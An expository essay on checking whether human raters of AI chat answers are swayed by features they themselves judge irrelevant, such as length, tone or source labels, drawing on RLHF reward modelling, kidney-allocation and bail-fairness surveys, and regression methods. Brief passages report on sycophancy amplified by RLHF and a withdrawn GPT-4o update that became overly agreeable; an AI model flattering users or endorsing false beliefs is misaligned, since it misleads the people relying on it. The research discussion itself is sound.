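# Asking raters which features should influence their approval

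## What does it mean to ask raters what should sway their approval?

Developers of AI chat systems collect human judgments of the systems' answers and use them in further training. The people who make these judgments, called raters, score a single answer or pick the better of two. Language models now do some of this work, but "rater" here means a person unless the text says otherwise. Length, tone, formatting and the naming of a source can all sway raters, though not always for good reason. One way to tell good reasons from bad is to ask raters whether, on reflection and apart from any particular answer, such a feature should count, and then compare what they say with how they rate.

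A rater who has thought about length might tell a researcher that an answer doesn't deserve a higher mark for being longer, then pick the longer answer in 75 of 100 pairs where both answers say nearly the same thing. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) gives a pair of this kind about the benefits of regular exercise. The short answer mentions the heart, the muscles and stress in ten words, while the long one takes about forty and uses the phrase "muscular fortification". A rater could repeatedly prefer answers like the long one without being careless or dishonest about her view of length.

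A feature here is any property of a response or its presentation that can vary, such as length. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) defines the term more narrowly, as a function that takes a request and a response and returns a number for some interpretable surface attribute. A word count fits that definition, but a label above the response naming its source requires the wider one because it is part of the presentation.

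### How a rater's leaning reaches the AI system

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the training method of that name (RLHF), divides the method into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow requests. They then collect human preferences and use them to train a reward model, a second model that scores a response to a request by predicting how much raters would approve of it. Finally, the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them in place of the raters, and the training procedure adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely.

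The most common way to fit a reward model is the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that the probability of a rater preferring response A to response B depends only on *d*, A's reward minus B's, and equals 1 / (1 + e^(−d)). If raters choose the padded version of an answer three times in four, the gap that fits their choices is the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.1. Padding then adds about 1.1 points of reward, even though nobody decided that it should.

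*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses how the last step affects such a gap. In its idealised version of training, the finished system gives each response its original probability multiplied by e^(βr), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one, where *r* is the response's reward and β measures how hard the training pushes for reward. Suppose the system originally wrote the short and the padded version equally often. With β at 1, it pads 75% of the time, which matches the raters. With β at 2, the odds of three to one become nine to one and it pads 90% of the time; with β at 3, about 96%. A system can therefore pad more often than its raters chose padding. The example is simplified, since real training only approximates the formula and real systems choose among far more than two answers, but it explains why a moderate leaning in the ratings deserves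 attention. The leaning has to be common, because a reward model learns from many raters and one person's quirk would have little effect.

Shapira and colleagues study sycophancy, the tendency of a system to endorse what the user believes even when it is false. Something like it occurred in a deployed model in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o and withdrew it within days because the model's responses had become noticeably more agreeable. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and such feedback can favour agreeable responses. The company thought the signal had likely amplified the shift, but it had changed several other things in the same update, so we cannot tell from this episode how much the clicks contributed.

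### Should it count, does it count, did it seem to count?

A rater who says "Length matters to me" may be stating a standard, describing her habits or explaining a choice she has just made. Each of these meanings needs its own term.

A rater's relevance verdict is her considered answer to whether a feature should affect her approval. She can give it without looking at any responses.

The captured weight is how much the feature actually affects her ratings, and a researcher estimates it from the ratings alone. One choice is not enough evidence, because the longer answer may have been better in other ways. The researcher needs many ratings of responses that differ in length and other features, and calculates how much the rating changes with length when the other measured features are held constant. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) does this for 1,396 raters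 pooled together, using 29,347 responses from 7,978 conversations. It compares only responses to the same request and expresses each weight as points on a 100-point scale.

Reported influence is a rater's own account of what affected her rating. For example, she might say she chose the second answer because it was clearer. She may be wrong about that, and even if she is right, we can't infer from her explanation whether clarity should have decided her choice.

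In the opening case, suppose the researcher shows the rater her choices and asks whether length influenced them. She says it did not. Her report then agrees with her verdict, but the 75 choices out of 100 contradict both. A more self-aware rater might reply that she keeps falling for the long ones. Her report then agrees with her captured weight, but her choices still go against her verdict. For the remaining combination, suppose she splits the padded pairs fifty-fifty, so that length has no influence on her choices, in line with her verdict. She remembers a run of long winners near the end, though, and tells the researcher that length must have swayed her. Her verdict and weight then agree, but her report is mistaken.

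A mismatch is a captured weight that the rater's verdict does not allow. The opening case has a mismatch whether she denies the influence or admits it, but not when she splits the pairs evenly. A researcher who relied only on her report would miss the mismatch when she denied the influence and record a false one when she split the pairs evenly. The check described here therefore compares the verdict with the captured weight and treats the report as separate evidence.

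A relevance verdict also differs from a general statement of priorities. In the data that Chen and colleagues analyse, participants had said how important it was to them that an AI language model be factual, creative, safe and so on. Nobody had asked them about length, yet of the twelve text features in the analysis, length had the strongest association with their ratings. The participants may have had firm views on whether length should count, but their stated priorities do not include those views, so anyone who wants a relevance verdict on length has to ask for it specifically.

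### Why influence alone is no fault

Not every captured weight is a bias, since ratings are supposed to respond to some features of a reply. Lambert compares two replies to a user who is panicking about a presentation the next day. One tells the user to practise, sleep and stop overthinking, while the other acknowledges the stress before suggesting a single practice run and some rest. A rater who prefers the warmer reply may be responding to what the user needed. This applies even more strongly to a reply to someone in grief, where a cold tone would be a defect. But a warm tone has no bearing on whether a mathematical proof is valid, so a rater who marks a proof up for kindness is responding to something irrelevant to its worth as a proof.

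Tone is the same feature in both cases and could have the same weight, so a verdict on tone in general is of little use unless we know what kind of request it covers. Length raises the same difficulty. Chen and colleagues find that raters favored longer responses more strongly when the conversation concerned a controversial topic. This may be a weakness in the raters, or they may rightly have wanted more than one side.

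Length can also be a proxy, a feature that matters only because it tends to accompany another. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that models may learn to favour long responses because they tend to be more comprehensive. Even their padded sentence about exercise mentions jogging, cycling and thirty minutes a day, which the short version leaves out. A rater who chose the padded sentence for those details could fairly say that they weren't swayed by length.

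Lamparth and colleagues give reasons to think that ratings alone cannot settle which influences are legitimate. They call a feature spurious when the true reward does not depend on it, once the request and all the other listed features are held fixed. The true reward is the quality that ratings are meant to track, and nobody observes it directly. Developers have preference data instead, and many different reward functions fit the same data. For example, if the longer answer in every pair is also the more complete one, a reward for length and a reward for completeness predict the same choices, and more pairs of that kind will never separate them.

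A researcher can lengthen an answer without adding content to test whether length by itself sways the rater, but this only improves the estimate of the captured weight. In a sample of training data that Bharadwaj and colleagues examined, annotators had picked the answer formatted as a list 65.5% of the time when the other answer had no list. Even if a careful experiment traced all of that preference to the formatting, it would not show whether the annotators have a weakness for lists or are right to find them easier to read. Someone has to decide which influences are legitimate, and that requires a judgment about standards that no estimate of influence can provide.

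### Why ask the rater?

In practice someone usually decides what should sway approval, often informally. Researchers may set the standard themselves. *One Bias After Another* (2026), a paper on biases in reward models, uses school mathematics problems and openly states what it calls its normative target: length need not be neutral everywhere, but it should not affect the reward when correctness is held fixed. Few people would object to that for school mathematics. Bharadwaj and colleagues instead measure reward models against human majorities, so an ideal model would favour padded answers about as often as people do. This method detects when a model has drifted away from its raters, but it doesn't treat the raters' own preference for padding as an error. Developers can also appeal to their own policies. The small group of users who tried the GPT-4o update before its release seemed to like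 it, but OpenAI judged the result a failure, citing its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave and discourages sycophancy.

Unlike these alternatives, asking raters what should sway their approval judges them by their own standard. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg (2021) make the case for this approach in medical ethics. *How AI Can Aid Bioethics* considers who should receive a donated kidney when there are too few, and proposes asking people which features of a patient should influence the decision and, separately, which should not. The second question is meant to identify "biases that people themselves recognize as biases". Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg argue that most people already accept that a moral judgment should not rest on ignorance, confusion or prejudice, since they criticise others on those grounds. Calling such a judgment an error therefore holds people to a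 standard of their own.

Much the same argument applies to ratings of AI responses. If a rater says that length should not count but her ratings reward it, her ratings conflict with her own standard. This objection doesn't apply to a rater who thinks long answers deserve credit for showing effort, even if the researcher thinks he is wrong.

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg concede that a survey can find out which features people think should matter, but not which ones really should. That may be enough for matters of taste, but it is less satisfactory where raters can be wrong about a fact. A rater who sincerely believes that a confident tone makes a medical claim more credible, and rates accordingly, is consistent, so checking only for conflict between what raters say should matter and how they rate won't reveal the mistake.

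The method raises two further worries. One is that raters' answers about what should sway their approval may have no bearing on their ratings. The question is worth asking because the answers and ratings conflict to some extent. But if they were entirely unrelated, we would start to suspect that raters were only saying what sounds sensible when a researcher asks, and it is disputed whether the answers or the ratings should then take precedence.

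The other worry is that the verdict may depend on how someone asks for it. A framing effect is a change in judgment caused by the way the same content is presented or asked about. In the standard example, people choose differently when a treatment is described as having a 90% survival rate than when the same treatment is described as having a 10% mortality rate. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite this example in arguing that ratings often fail to express settled preferences, and there is no obvious reason why verdicts would be exempt from this problem. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg themselves note that people judge the same case differently on different days and under different wordings.

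The rater said that a longer answer should not gain marks for its length, but the researcher could have asked her instead whether a shorter answer should lose marks for its brevity. The two questions are equivalent when she is choosing between two answers, but the word "brevity" may make her think of curt, unhelpful replies, and she may say yes. Her 75 choices of the longer answer out of 100 would then break the rule she gave under the first wording and follow the rule she gave under the second. The researcher's choice of wording would determine whether she was at fault, which would reintroduce an outside standard.

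## How can a rater be asked which features should count?

The most detailed procedures for asking people which features should count come from research outside AI chat systems. Researchers developed them to learn who people think should receive a donated kidney and what information they think a court may fairly use in bail decisions. Those decisions have much more serious consequences than a choice between two chat answers, but a researcher who asks raters about length or tone has to solve many of the same problems.

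### The kidney method, step by step

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg want a computer model that predicts how a person would allocate kidneys if she were informed, unconfused and unbiased. A surgeon who gets a call at three in the morning and has minutes to choose a recipient could compare his choice with the model's prediction and think again if the two differed. The researchers start from the features that people themselves name. They don't start from a moral theory, because people disagree about which theory is right. They also don't let a program learn from raw judgments alone, because it would need a huge amount of data and its predictions wouldn't come with reasons that people would recognise.

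Researchers ask the public, doctors and hospital administrators which features of a patient should and should not influence who gets a kidney. Participants describe the same feature in different words, or too vaguely, and in a survey that takes a few minutes they may not think of every feature they would call relevant. The researchers therefore merge duplicates, clarify vague answers and add features that ethicists have proposed. This editing can introduce the researchers' own assumptions, so they show the edited list to new participants, who say whether they agree with it and what they would add or remove. This may take several rounds. The researchers end up with three lists of features, those people see as relevant, those they see as irrelevant and those they disagree about.

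In the team's early surveys, the vast majority of participants wanted the decision to ignore a patient's race, religion, gender, sexual orientation, political views, wealth and dependence on government aid. Almost all accepted counting urgency, time on the waiting list and the likelihood of a successful transplant. They disagreed about whether to count mental health, criminal record and the number of dependants.

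The lists don't specify how much each feature should count. Researchers could ask for weights directly, but Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg think that people are better at identifying relevant features than at saying how much each should count, so they construct cases in which the features conflict. In *AI Methods in Bioethics*, Skorburg, Sinnott-Armstrong and Conitzer (2020) give an example in which patient A is 34, has two dependants and has been having three alcoholic drinks a day, while patient B is 46, has one dependant and has no history of drinking. On the team's website, participants can also choose to flip a coin, which suggests that they see no significant difference between the patients. The number of possible conflicts grows exponentially with the number of features, so researchers can present only the most informative ones.

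A machine-learning program then estimates which features drive each person's choices and how they interact, and the researchers test and improve the resulting model on new cases. As a last step, if people consistently say that race or religion should not count but still use it when choosing, Skorburg and colleagues would correct the model to ignore it. To detect ignorance, researchers can give participants different amounts of information and see whether their choices change. To detect confusion, they can describe patients by three, six or nine features. A participant who gives a feature great weight only when nine are shown may have lost track of what matters to her.

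The program learns from features that participants have called relevant, which keeps the model readable and reduces the data it needs. But a researcher who wants to test raters against their verdicts can't use a model that contains only approved features to find out whether a forbidden one swayed their choices. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg themselves note that detecting bias takes data on the forbidden features, so she has to keep measuring the features that raters have ruled out. She could hide some of these from raters, such as a label that names an answer's source, but she can't hide an answer's length.

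Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg also reply to several objections. They concede that moral considerations don't have fixed weights that can be added up, and hope that machine learning will capture some of the interactions. They answer the objection that wording sways people's judgments by saying that a model can predict what someone would say after seeing both versions, if researchers know how the wording shifts a judgment. Others fear that doctors who rely on such a model will lose their own skill at moral judgment, but the two consider this danger overblown and outweighed by the benefits. These replies rest more on expectations than on results, since the paper describes a research plan with some preliminary surveys, and Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg say they have not tried out all the proposed corrections.

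### What people said about kidneys

Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, ran a short version of the procedure on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They asked 100 people to name four patient attributes that a kidney policy "morally ought to take into account" and four that it ought not to. Two researchers independently sorted the answers into categories, and the team kept the top three. Age received 80 mentions as something that ought to count and 10 as something that ought not. Health behaviour, such as diet and drug use, received 53 and 5, and general health unrelated to kidney disease received 44 and 9. The numbers were much lower for dependants (18 and 5) and criminal record (9 and 4).

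The low counts are hard to interpret. Criminal record came up 13 times in all, so the great majority of participants gave no verdict on it. Freedman and colleagues point out that 30 of them might have said yes if asked directly. The high count for age is also doubtful, because the instructions used age as an example.

Freedman and colleagues then gave each attribute two possible values. A patient was 30 or 70 years old, had taken one drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and had either no other major health problem or skin cancer in remission. These values made eight patients and 28 pairs, and 289 new participants judged every pair. The young, healthy patient who rarely drank won 94% of comparisons, and the old, heavy-drinking patient with a history of cancer won 6.4%. Within each age group, participants preferred a light drinker who had had cancer to a heavy drinker who had not.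 This preference fits the open lists, where health behaviour came up more often than general health. Freedman and colleagues warn that it may not hold for other illnesses and habits.

They left race out of the patient descriptions so that their algorithm could not learn to use it, though they acknowledged that subtler biases might remain. This is a reasonable way to design an allocation system, but it means we can't tell whether participants who objected to using race would have ignored it in their own judgments.

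Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 people in the United States, a small sample that allowed for more detail. Each participant imagined joining a hospital committee as a community member, free to propose whatever rules they believed best. The interviewer asked which features of a patient the hospital should consider, and why, and then which it should not. The interviewer then presented a list of nine features, including age, obesity and criminal record, and asked about any that the participant had not yet mentioned.

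Participants then thought aloud while making three comparisons. A small program created the first one on the spot from two features the participant had called relevant. One feature favoured patient A, the other favoured patient B, and everything else was equal. For example, if a participant had named waiting time and dependants, A might have three dependants and one year on the list, while B had no dependants and seven years. The other two comparisons were the same for everyone and described each patient by six features. Both were hard cases, and participants split 14 to 6 on one and 12 to 8 on the other.

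Almost all participants named race, gender, religion and sexual orientation as irrelevant without being shown a list. For other features, participants' reasons mattered as much as their answers. Some thought a patient's smoking or drinking was relevant because it predicted how well the patient would look after a new kidney. Others thought it was relevant because patients bear some responsibility for harming themselves. A questionnaire that asked only whether the habit was relevant would not distinguish these groups, though presumably only the second would still count it against someone who had quit for good.

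Ten of the 20 used thresholds or other non-linear rules. Some cared whether a patient had dependants but not how many. One said that the suffering would be enormous whether one child lost a parent or two did. Others counted time on the waiting list only once it reached five to ten years, after the interviewer told them that this is the average life expectancy on dialysis. A model that gave each year of waiting the same weight would misdescribe how these people decide, even if it often predicted their choices.

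Four participants changed their opinions during the interview. Two revised their view of dependants when the interviewer asked for their reasons. Another had said that a patient's weekly working hours after the transplant should not matter, but in the second comparison began to treat them as a sign of quality of life, "even though I said that shouldn't matter". A researcher who saw only the participant's stated view and final choice would record a mismatch. The spoken reasoning suggests that the participant had found working hours useful as a proxy, though the participant might also have been making an excuse for a choice already half made. Keswani and colleagues interpret such changes as learning. They also acknowledge that people may have had considerations they never mentioned, so thinking aloud doesn't fully settle which explanation is right.

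Finally, participants rated how well five decision strategies matched their own. Many favoured giving each feature a priority weight and then adding or comparing the weights, but when questioned further, they could say only that some features mattered more than others. This supports Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg's decision to estimate weights from choices instead of asking for them.

### Relevant, acceptable or fair?

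Grgić-Hlača, Gummadi and colleagues (2018), in *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, asked the slightly different question of which features it is fair to use. They studied COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Participants read that judges in Broward County, Florida, had started using a program to help them decide whom to release on bail. For each of ten features, they saw a sample question from the COMPAS questionnaire and rated on a seven-point scale how much they agreed that it was fair to use the feature for that decision. The researchers had first tested the wording on five people who thought aloud as they answered.

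The main survey had 576 participants, 196 from Mechanical Turk and 380 from a panel that roughly matched the American population. In the Mechanical Turk group, 95% thought it fair to use the defendant's current charges and 94% the defendant's own criminal history. Only 26% thought the same about the criminal history of family and friends, and 21% about education and behaviour at school. The group split almost evenly on personality, with 46% calling it fair and 44% unfair. For five of the ten features, more than half the group judged their use unfair. The panel ranked the features similarly but disagreed more.

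Participants also rated each feature on eight properties, including whether it was relevant to the decision, was private, was under the defendant's control, and could cause the defendant to breach bail. A single formula used these ratings to predict whether a participant would call a feature fair. It was right about 88% of the time in the Mechanical Turk group, where guessing "fair" every time would have been right about 57% of the time. Relevance had the strongest association with a "fair" verdict, with each additional point multiplying the odds by 2.47.

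Reliability, privacy and control also made a difference, independently of relevance. Someone could believe that a defendant's family history predicts crime and still think it unfair to hold it against him. A rater of AI responses might likewise believe that a famous publisher's name predicts accuracy, but think an answer should get no credit for the name because an unknown writer deserves the same hearing. Her answer would therefore depend on whether a researcher asked if the source was relevant or if it was fair to use.

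Questions about features also differ in whether they concern what is permitted or what is required. *A Human-in-the-loop Framework to Construct Context-aware Mathematical Notions of Outcome Fairness* (2019), which also concerns criminal risk prediction, includes a question about which attributes are "morally acceptable" as a basis for decisions. Freedman and colleagues asked what a policy ought to take into account, which is closer to a requirement. To find mismatches, a researcher needs to know what a rater permits. If a rater finds it acceptable for a friendly tone to count, her ratings don't break her rule whether or not tone sways them. If she says that tone ought to count and it never does, she has departed from her standard in a different way, by neglecting something she thinks is important.

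Grgić-Hlača and colleagues conclude from the success of their single formula that participants seemed to reason in much the same way from a feature's properties to its fairness, and to disagree mostly about the properties, especially about what causes what. The evidence is correlational, and people who already think a feature is unfair may rate it as less relevant for that reason. As a partial check, the researchers had asked a separate group about the properties without mentioning fairness, and its answers were very similar, but people in that group could have formed opinions about fairness without being asked. If the conclusion carries over to AI responses, two raters may disagree about length because they disagree about whether longer answers tend to be more complete. Evidence could settle that question, which is a reason to ask raters what they believe about a feature as well as whether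 it should count.

### What each question format loses

An open list lets raters name features that the researcher hasn't thought of, but it records only what comes to mind. This is a worse problem for chat answers than for decisions about kidneys. A rater who lists what should count will probably write down accuracy and clarity. She may never have noticed the influences most worth checking, so her list is likely to omit the features the researcher wants to test. An omission doesn't show that she thinks a feature shouldn't count, because she may not have thought of it.

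With importance scales, such as those participants in the PRISM dataset used to rate general qualities of language models, raters judge every feature and can express degrees of importance. But their ratings can be ambiguous. "Length is important" could come from someone who wants long answers or from someone who wants short ones. Raters also can't use the scale to express a threshold, such as the view that an answer should be long enough to be complete and gains nothing after that. Ratings in the middle of the scale are especially hard to interpret. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues' formula got a third of the neutral ratings wrong, compared with 1% of the ratings at the "fair" end, and they suggest that people who choose the midpoint may have no clear reasoning behind it. But a rater with clear views could also choose the midpoint if she thinks that tone is vital in some answers and irrelevant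 in others.

A question that offers "yes", "no" and "it depends" comes closest to a relevance verdict. The third option saves a rater with a qualified view from misstating it, but it also lets her avoid committing herself, because "it depends" alone is compatible with any pattern of ratings. The option is useful only if the researcher then asks what the answer depends on. Even then, a rater who would let warmth break a tie and one who would let it outweigh a mistake would both answer "yes".

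A researcher can make the question concrete by showing raters two responses that differ in one feature, so that they don't each have to imagine what a "warm" answer is. In 12 of Freedman and colleagues' 28 pairs, the patients differed in one attribute, such as two healthy 30-year-olds, one of whom drank heavily. In the other 16, they differed in two or three. Where those attributes favored different patients, the choice shows which had more weight, but not whether either should count.

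To get a verdict on whether a difference between two answers should count, the researcher has to ask for one, as in "Should this difference affect which one you prefer?" Asking "Which answer is better?" produces another rating, and many such ratings give the captured weight. The answers on the screen may still sway the verdict as they sway ratings, which is a reason to ask the general question first.

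Pairs also need an option for no preference, like the coin flip in the kidney surveys, but it isn't always clear what a rater means by choosing it. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg distinguish whether a feature is relevant from whether a difference in it is significant. Someone who cares about life expectancy might still flip a coin between patients who would gain 20 and 21 years. Similarly, a rater who has no preference between responses of 200 and 210 words has told us little about whether length matters, so the difference should be large. It is difficult to make the difference large without changing the content, as the padded sentence about exercise showed. Each pair also concerns a single request, which limits what we can conclude about other requests.

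### When the answer is "it depends"

The most serious loss in all these formats is information about conditional relevance. A feature is conditionally relevant for a rater if she thinks it should count in some circumstances and not in others. "Tone counts for condolences, not for code" is a definite verdict of this kind. The kidney studies contain many others. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg observe that many people see having five or ten children as a reason to give a parent a kidney, but that it may count for less or nothing if the parent has a conviction for child abuse. One of Keswani and colleagues' participants gave waiting time more weight when the patients were similar in other respects.

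Suppose a warm tone raises a rater's scores by 10 points on condolence letters and by 4 points on answers about code, and she rates equal numbers of each, so warmth adds 7 points on average. If the form recorded only that tone should count, all 7 points would appear legitimate and the researcher would miss the influence on code. If it recorded only that tone should not count, the researcher would object to all 7, including the credit she gives condolence letters on purpose. If it recorded that tone should count for condolence letters but not for code, only the 4 points for code would conflict with her verdict.

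Whether a rater thinks a feature should count can depend on more than the type of request. She may think that warmth should count unless the answer contains a dangerous error, or that length should count up to a certain point. Her view may also depend on the effects of using the feature. *Algorithmic Fairness* (2025), drawing on earlier work by Grgić-Hlača and others, distinguishes people who consider a feature fair to use without knowing its effects, those who consider it fair if it makes predictions more accurate, and those who consider it fair even if it increases disparity between groups. Someone may therefore reject a feature at first but accept it after learning that it improves accuracy. *Beyond Distributive Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Grgić-Hlača, Zafar and colleagues, 2018) found on two datasets that an algorithm had to lose some accuracy to respect people's views about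 which features are fair.

For chat answers, a rater can be asked whether length should count if longer answers are usually more complete. A rater who says yes to this but no to length by itself is treating length as a proxy for completeness. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg propose separating a proxy from what it stands for by varying one while holding the other fixed, for example by changing a patient's life expectancy but not age or health. To separate length from completeness, a question can describe two answers of different lengths that contain the same information.

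There are too many possible conditions to ask about them all. Three features, five types of request and three further conditions would already make 45 questions. Keswani and colleagues suggest supplementing surveys with short interviews, which could keep the number down. A few raters would explain what their verdicts depend on, and everyone else would answer closed questions about the conditions those raters mentioned most often.

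It also matters when a rater states her conditions. If she states them after seeing her own ratings, she can excuse almost anything. Stating them beforehand helps researchers tell confusion from a sensible response to context, a problem that Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg leave open. If a rater has already said that tone matters more in condolences, a researcher has good reason not to "correct" the extra weight she gives it there. A change of weight that she never mentioned is harder to interpret, since she may have been confused or may not have thought of the condition.

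### A sample set of questions

The following questions are illustrative, and a researcher would need to try them out before relying on them. The first question is open-ended, the content is held fixed in questions about length, and the rater is asked separately about the beliefs on which a verdict may rest. When asked whether a feature should affect her choice, she can answer yes (and in which direction), no, that it depends, or that she has no view. If she says that it depends, she describes one request where the feature should count and one where it should not.

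1. When you choose between two answers from an AI system, which of their features should affect your choice, and which should not?
2. Two answers give the same information equally clearly, but one is twice as long. Should the difference in length affect your choice?
3. In your experience, do longer answers usually contain more of what you need? If so, should you favour a longer answer before you have checked what it contains?
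4. Two answers have the same content, but one has a warm tone and the other a neutral tone. Should the warmth affect your choice if the request is for a letter of condolence? What if it is for help with computer code, or for the safe dose of a medicine?
5. If the warm answer contains a factual error and the neutral one does not, should the warmth still count for anything?
6. Two answers are identical word for word. A label names a doctor as the author of one and an AI system as the author of the other. Should the label affect your choice if you can check the claims yourself? What if you can't?
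7. If doctors' answers are more often correct, is it fair to favour an answer because of the label?
8. Here are two letters of condolence that differ only in warmth. Before you say which you prefer, should this difference affect your choice?

A rater may say that warmth should count when the request is for condolences but not when it is for code. The researcher can test both judgments only if the rater later scores warm and neutral answers to both kinds of request.

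## How can ratings be tested against the verdict?

Once a rater has said which features should count, a researcher has to find out which ones affect the ratings. She can estimate each feature's weight from ordinary ratings, or she can write pairs of answers that differ in one feature and see which answer the rater picks. Ordinary ratings are plentiful and realistic, but the answers differ in length, tone and accuracy all at once, so it is hard to tell which difference influenced the rating. The pairs give better evidence about cause, but they take work to write and may not resemble the answers raters usually see.

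### Working backwards from ordinary ratings

Psychologists call the first method policy capturing. They give a judge many cases with several measured features each, record a score for every case, and fit the equation

Y = b₀ + b₁X₁ + b₂X₂ + … + bₖXₖ + e

where Y is the score, the X's are the values of the k features, b₀ is a constant and e is whatever the features leave unexplained. Beckstead (2007), in *A note on determining the number of cues used in judgment analysis*, interprets each weight b as the amount by which the predicted score changes when that feature rises by one unit and the others stay the same. A series of papers in 1964 gave this approach an important impetus, according to *Determinants of linear judgment*, by showing how statistical methods could capture the way people judge. Researchers have since applied it to doctors, psychiatrists and judges of livestock.

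For AI responses, X₁ might be length in hundreds of words and X₂ an accuracy score. The weight on length is then measured in rating points per 100 words. *Measuring the importance of cues in policy capturing* argues for leaving weights in such raw units, because the weights should then stay the same when the correlation between features changes. Raw units also suit a comparison with verdicts, since a rater can understand "five points per 100 words" and say whether she accepts it.

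The researcher should compare responses to the same request. A request for a week's meal plan gets a longer answer than a request for the capital of Peru, and a rater may also enjoy conversations about food more. If the researcher pooled responses to different requests, she could mistake that enjoyment for a preference for longer answers. Chen and colleagues compared only responses to the same request when they made their estimates from the PRISM ratings.

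When the rater picks one of two answers, the researcher works with the differences between them:

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d = b₁Δ₁ + b₂Δ₂ + … + bₖΔₖ

Each Δ is A's value on a feature minus B's, and d is the log-odds (the natural logarithm of the odds) that the rater prefers A. This is the Bradley–Terry formula again, with the difference in reward written as a sum of weighted features. The researcher can add a constant in case the rater tends to pick whichever answer comes first.

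Suppose she fits this formula to one rater's choices and finds that the log-odds of preferring an answer rise by 0.5 for every extra 100 words and by 0.8 for every extra point of accuracy. Answer A is 200 words longer than answer B and one point less accurate. The log-odds of preferring A are 2 × 0.5 − 0.8 = 0.2, so A wins with probability 0.55. Without the length term, the log-odds are −0.8 and A wins with probability 0.31. If the rater has called length irrelevant, the choices conflict with that verdict, and the conflict changes which answer is more likely to win. By the rater's own standard, B should win about 69 times in 100, but it wins only about 45.

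The ratio of the weights shows that one point of accuracy is worth 160 extra words to the rater. If A were only 100 words longer, B would still be the favourite, but its chance of winning would be 57%, compared with 69% without the length term. Someone who looked only at winners would miss this mismatch.

A single weight per feature can't represent every verdict. To test a verdict that tone should count in condolence letters but not in answers about code, the researcher has to estimate a separate weight for tone in each. If the rater thinks length should count only until an answer is complete, the researcher needs a term that lets the weight change with length. She should choose these terms based on the verdict before she looks at the ratings, because with enough terms she could make almost any pattern of ratings look consistent with the verdict.

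The figure of 0.31 also depends on the 0.5 being the effect of length. Longer answers may contain more examples, and if the researcher has not measured examples, some of their influence will end up in the weight on length. Aguinis and Bradley (2014) point out in *Best Practice Recommendations for Designing and Implementing Experimental Vignette Methodology Studies* that a study which only observes how things vary together can't rule out such alternative explanations. Measuring more features helps, but the researcher never knows that she has measured them all.

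The researcher also has to be careful about who scores accuracy. *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking et al., 2024) found that the assertiveness of a response skews how many factual errors people perceive in it. If the rater supplied the accuracy scores, a confident tone could raise them. The weight on accuracy would then absorb part of tone's influence, and the analysis would understate how much tone affects the verdict. She could avoid most of this by having independent experts check the claims and score accuracy.

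### Changing one feature at a time

In an experiment, the researcher chooses each response's features, so features that occur together in ordinary answers can be separated. Aguinis and Bradley describe a study by Skarlicki and Turner in which participants rated 32 imaginary job applicants. The applicants varied on five features with two levels each, giving 32 possible combinations. In a set that contains every combination once, the features are uncorrelated, so a link between one feature and the ratings can't be due to the other four.

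The simplest test for AI responses uses a pair that differs in one feature. The researcher takes an answer and writes a longer version with the same claims, or changes only the label that names its author. She shows the two versions in random order. If the rater picks the longer version in 75 of 100 such pairs, the extra length adds about 1.1 to the log-odds, as in the earlier Bradley–Terry example. We don't need to know the rater's other weights, because everything else in the pair is equal.

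The content of the two versions is often not quite equal, as with the padded sentence about exercise. Making a text warmer adds words, so an editor who wants to keep the length fixed has to cut something else. Before using the pairs, the researcher should ask people who don't know the purpose of the study whether both versions make the same claims. Labels are the easiest case because the text can be identical.

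A rater who sees pair after pair of short and padded answers will probably guess what is being tested, and she may then rate them to match her verdict. Mixing the edited pairs with ordinary ones makes this less likely.

Even a clean experiment establishes only the effect of a particular edit. Filler sentences may put a rater off in a way that the natural length of a thorough answer does not. A rater who uses length just to break ties would also show a strong preference when edited answers differ only in length, but hardly any in ordinary pairs, where the answers usually differ in accuracy too. Both estimates would be correct for the pairs they came from, so a researcher who wants to know whether length distorts the ratings used in training would have to look at ordinary pairs as well.

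### When length stands in for completeness

A rater might say that length should not count but completeness should, yet rate longer answers higher. Whether she has broken her own rule depends on how length affects her ratings.

The total effect of length is the change in her approval when an answer gets longer and the features that usually accompany length change too. The direct effect is the change when the answer gets longer but its completeness stays the same. Only a direct effect would contradict her verdict. If length affects her ratings only because longer answers cover more of what the user needs, her ratings are consistent with her verdict, however large the total effect is.

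The worked example held accuracy fixed but not completeness. Suppose that 100 extra words cover, on average, half a point more of what the user asked about, and that each point covered adds 0.8 to the log-odds. Completeness then accounts for 0.4 of the 0.5 that the researcher attributed to each 100 words, leaving a direct length effect of 0.1. If answer A's 200 extra words cover one more point, its log-odds are 0.2 for length, plus 0.8 for completeness, minus 0.8 for accuracy, which is 0.2 as before. Removing the illegitimate 0.2 for length leaves zero, so the two answers are level by the rater's own standard. The earlier figure of 0.31 was too low because it also removed the credit A received for completeness.

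A researcher can separate the effects of length and completeness by writing four versions of an answer: short with few points, short with many (terse), long with few (padded), and long with many. Comparing long and short versions with the same number of points gives the direct effect of length, and comparing versions of the same length with many and few points gives the effect of completeness.

In an awkward intermediate case, a rater in a hurry sees a long answer, assumes that it is complete and chooses it without checking. She cares about completeness, but she is responding to length and would choose a padded answer just as readily. This appears as a direct effect of length in the four-version experiment. It is a mismatch unless she has said that a rater may favour a longer answer before checking what it contains, which is why one of the sample questions covered this.

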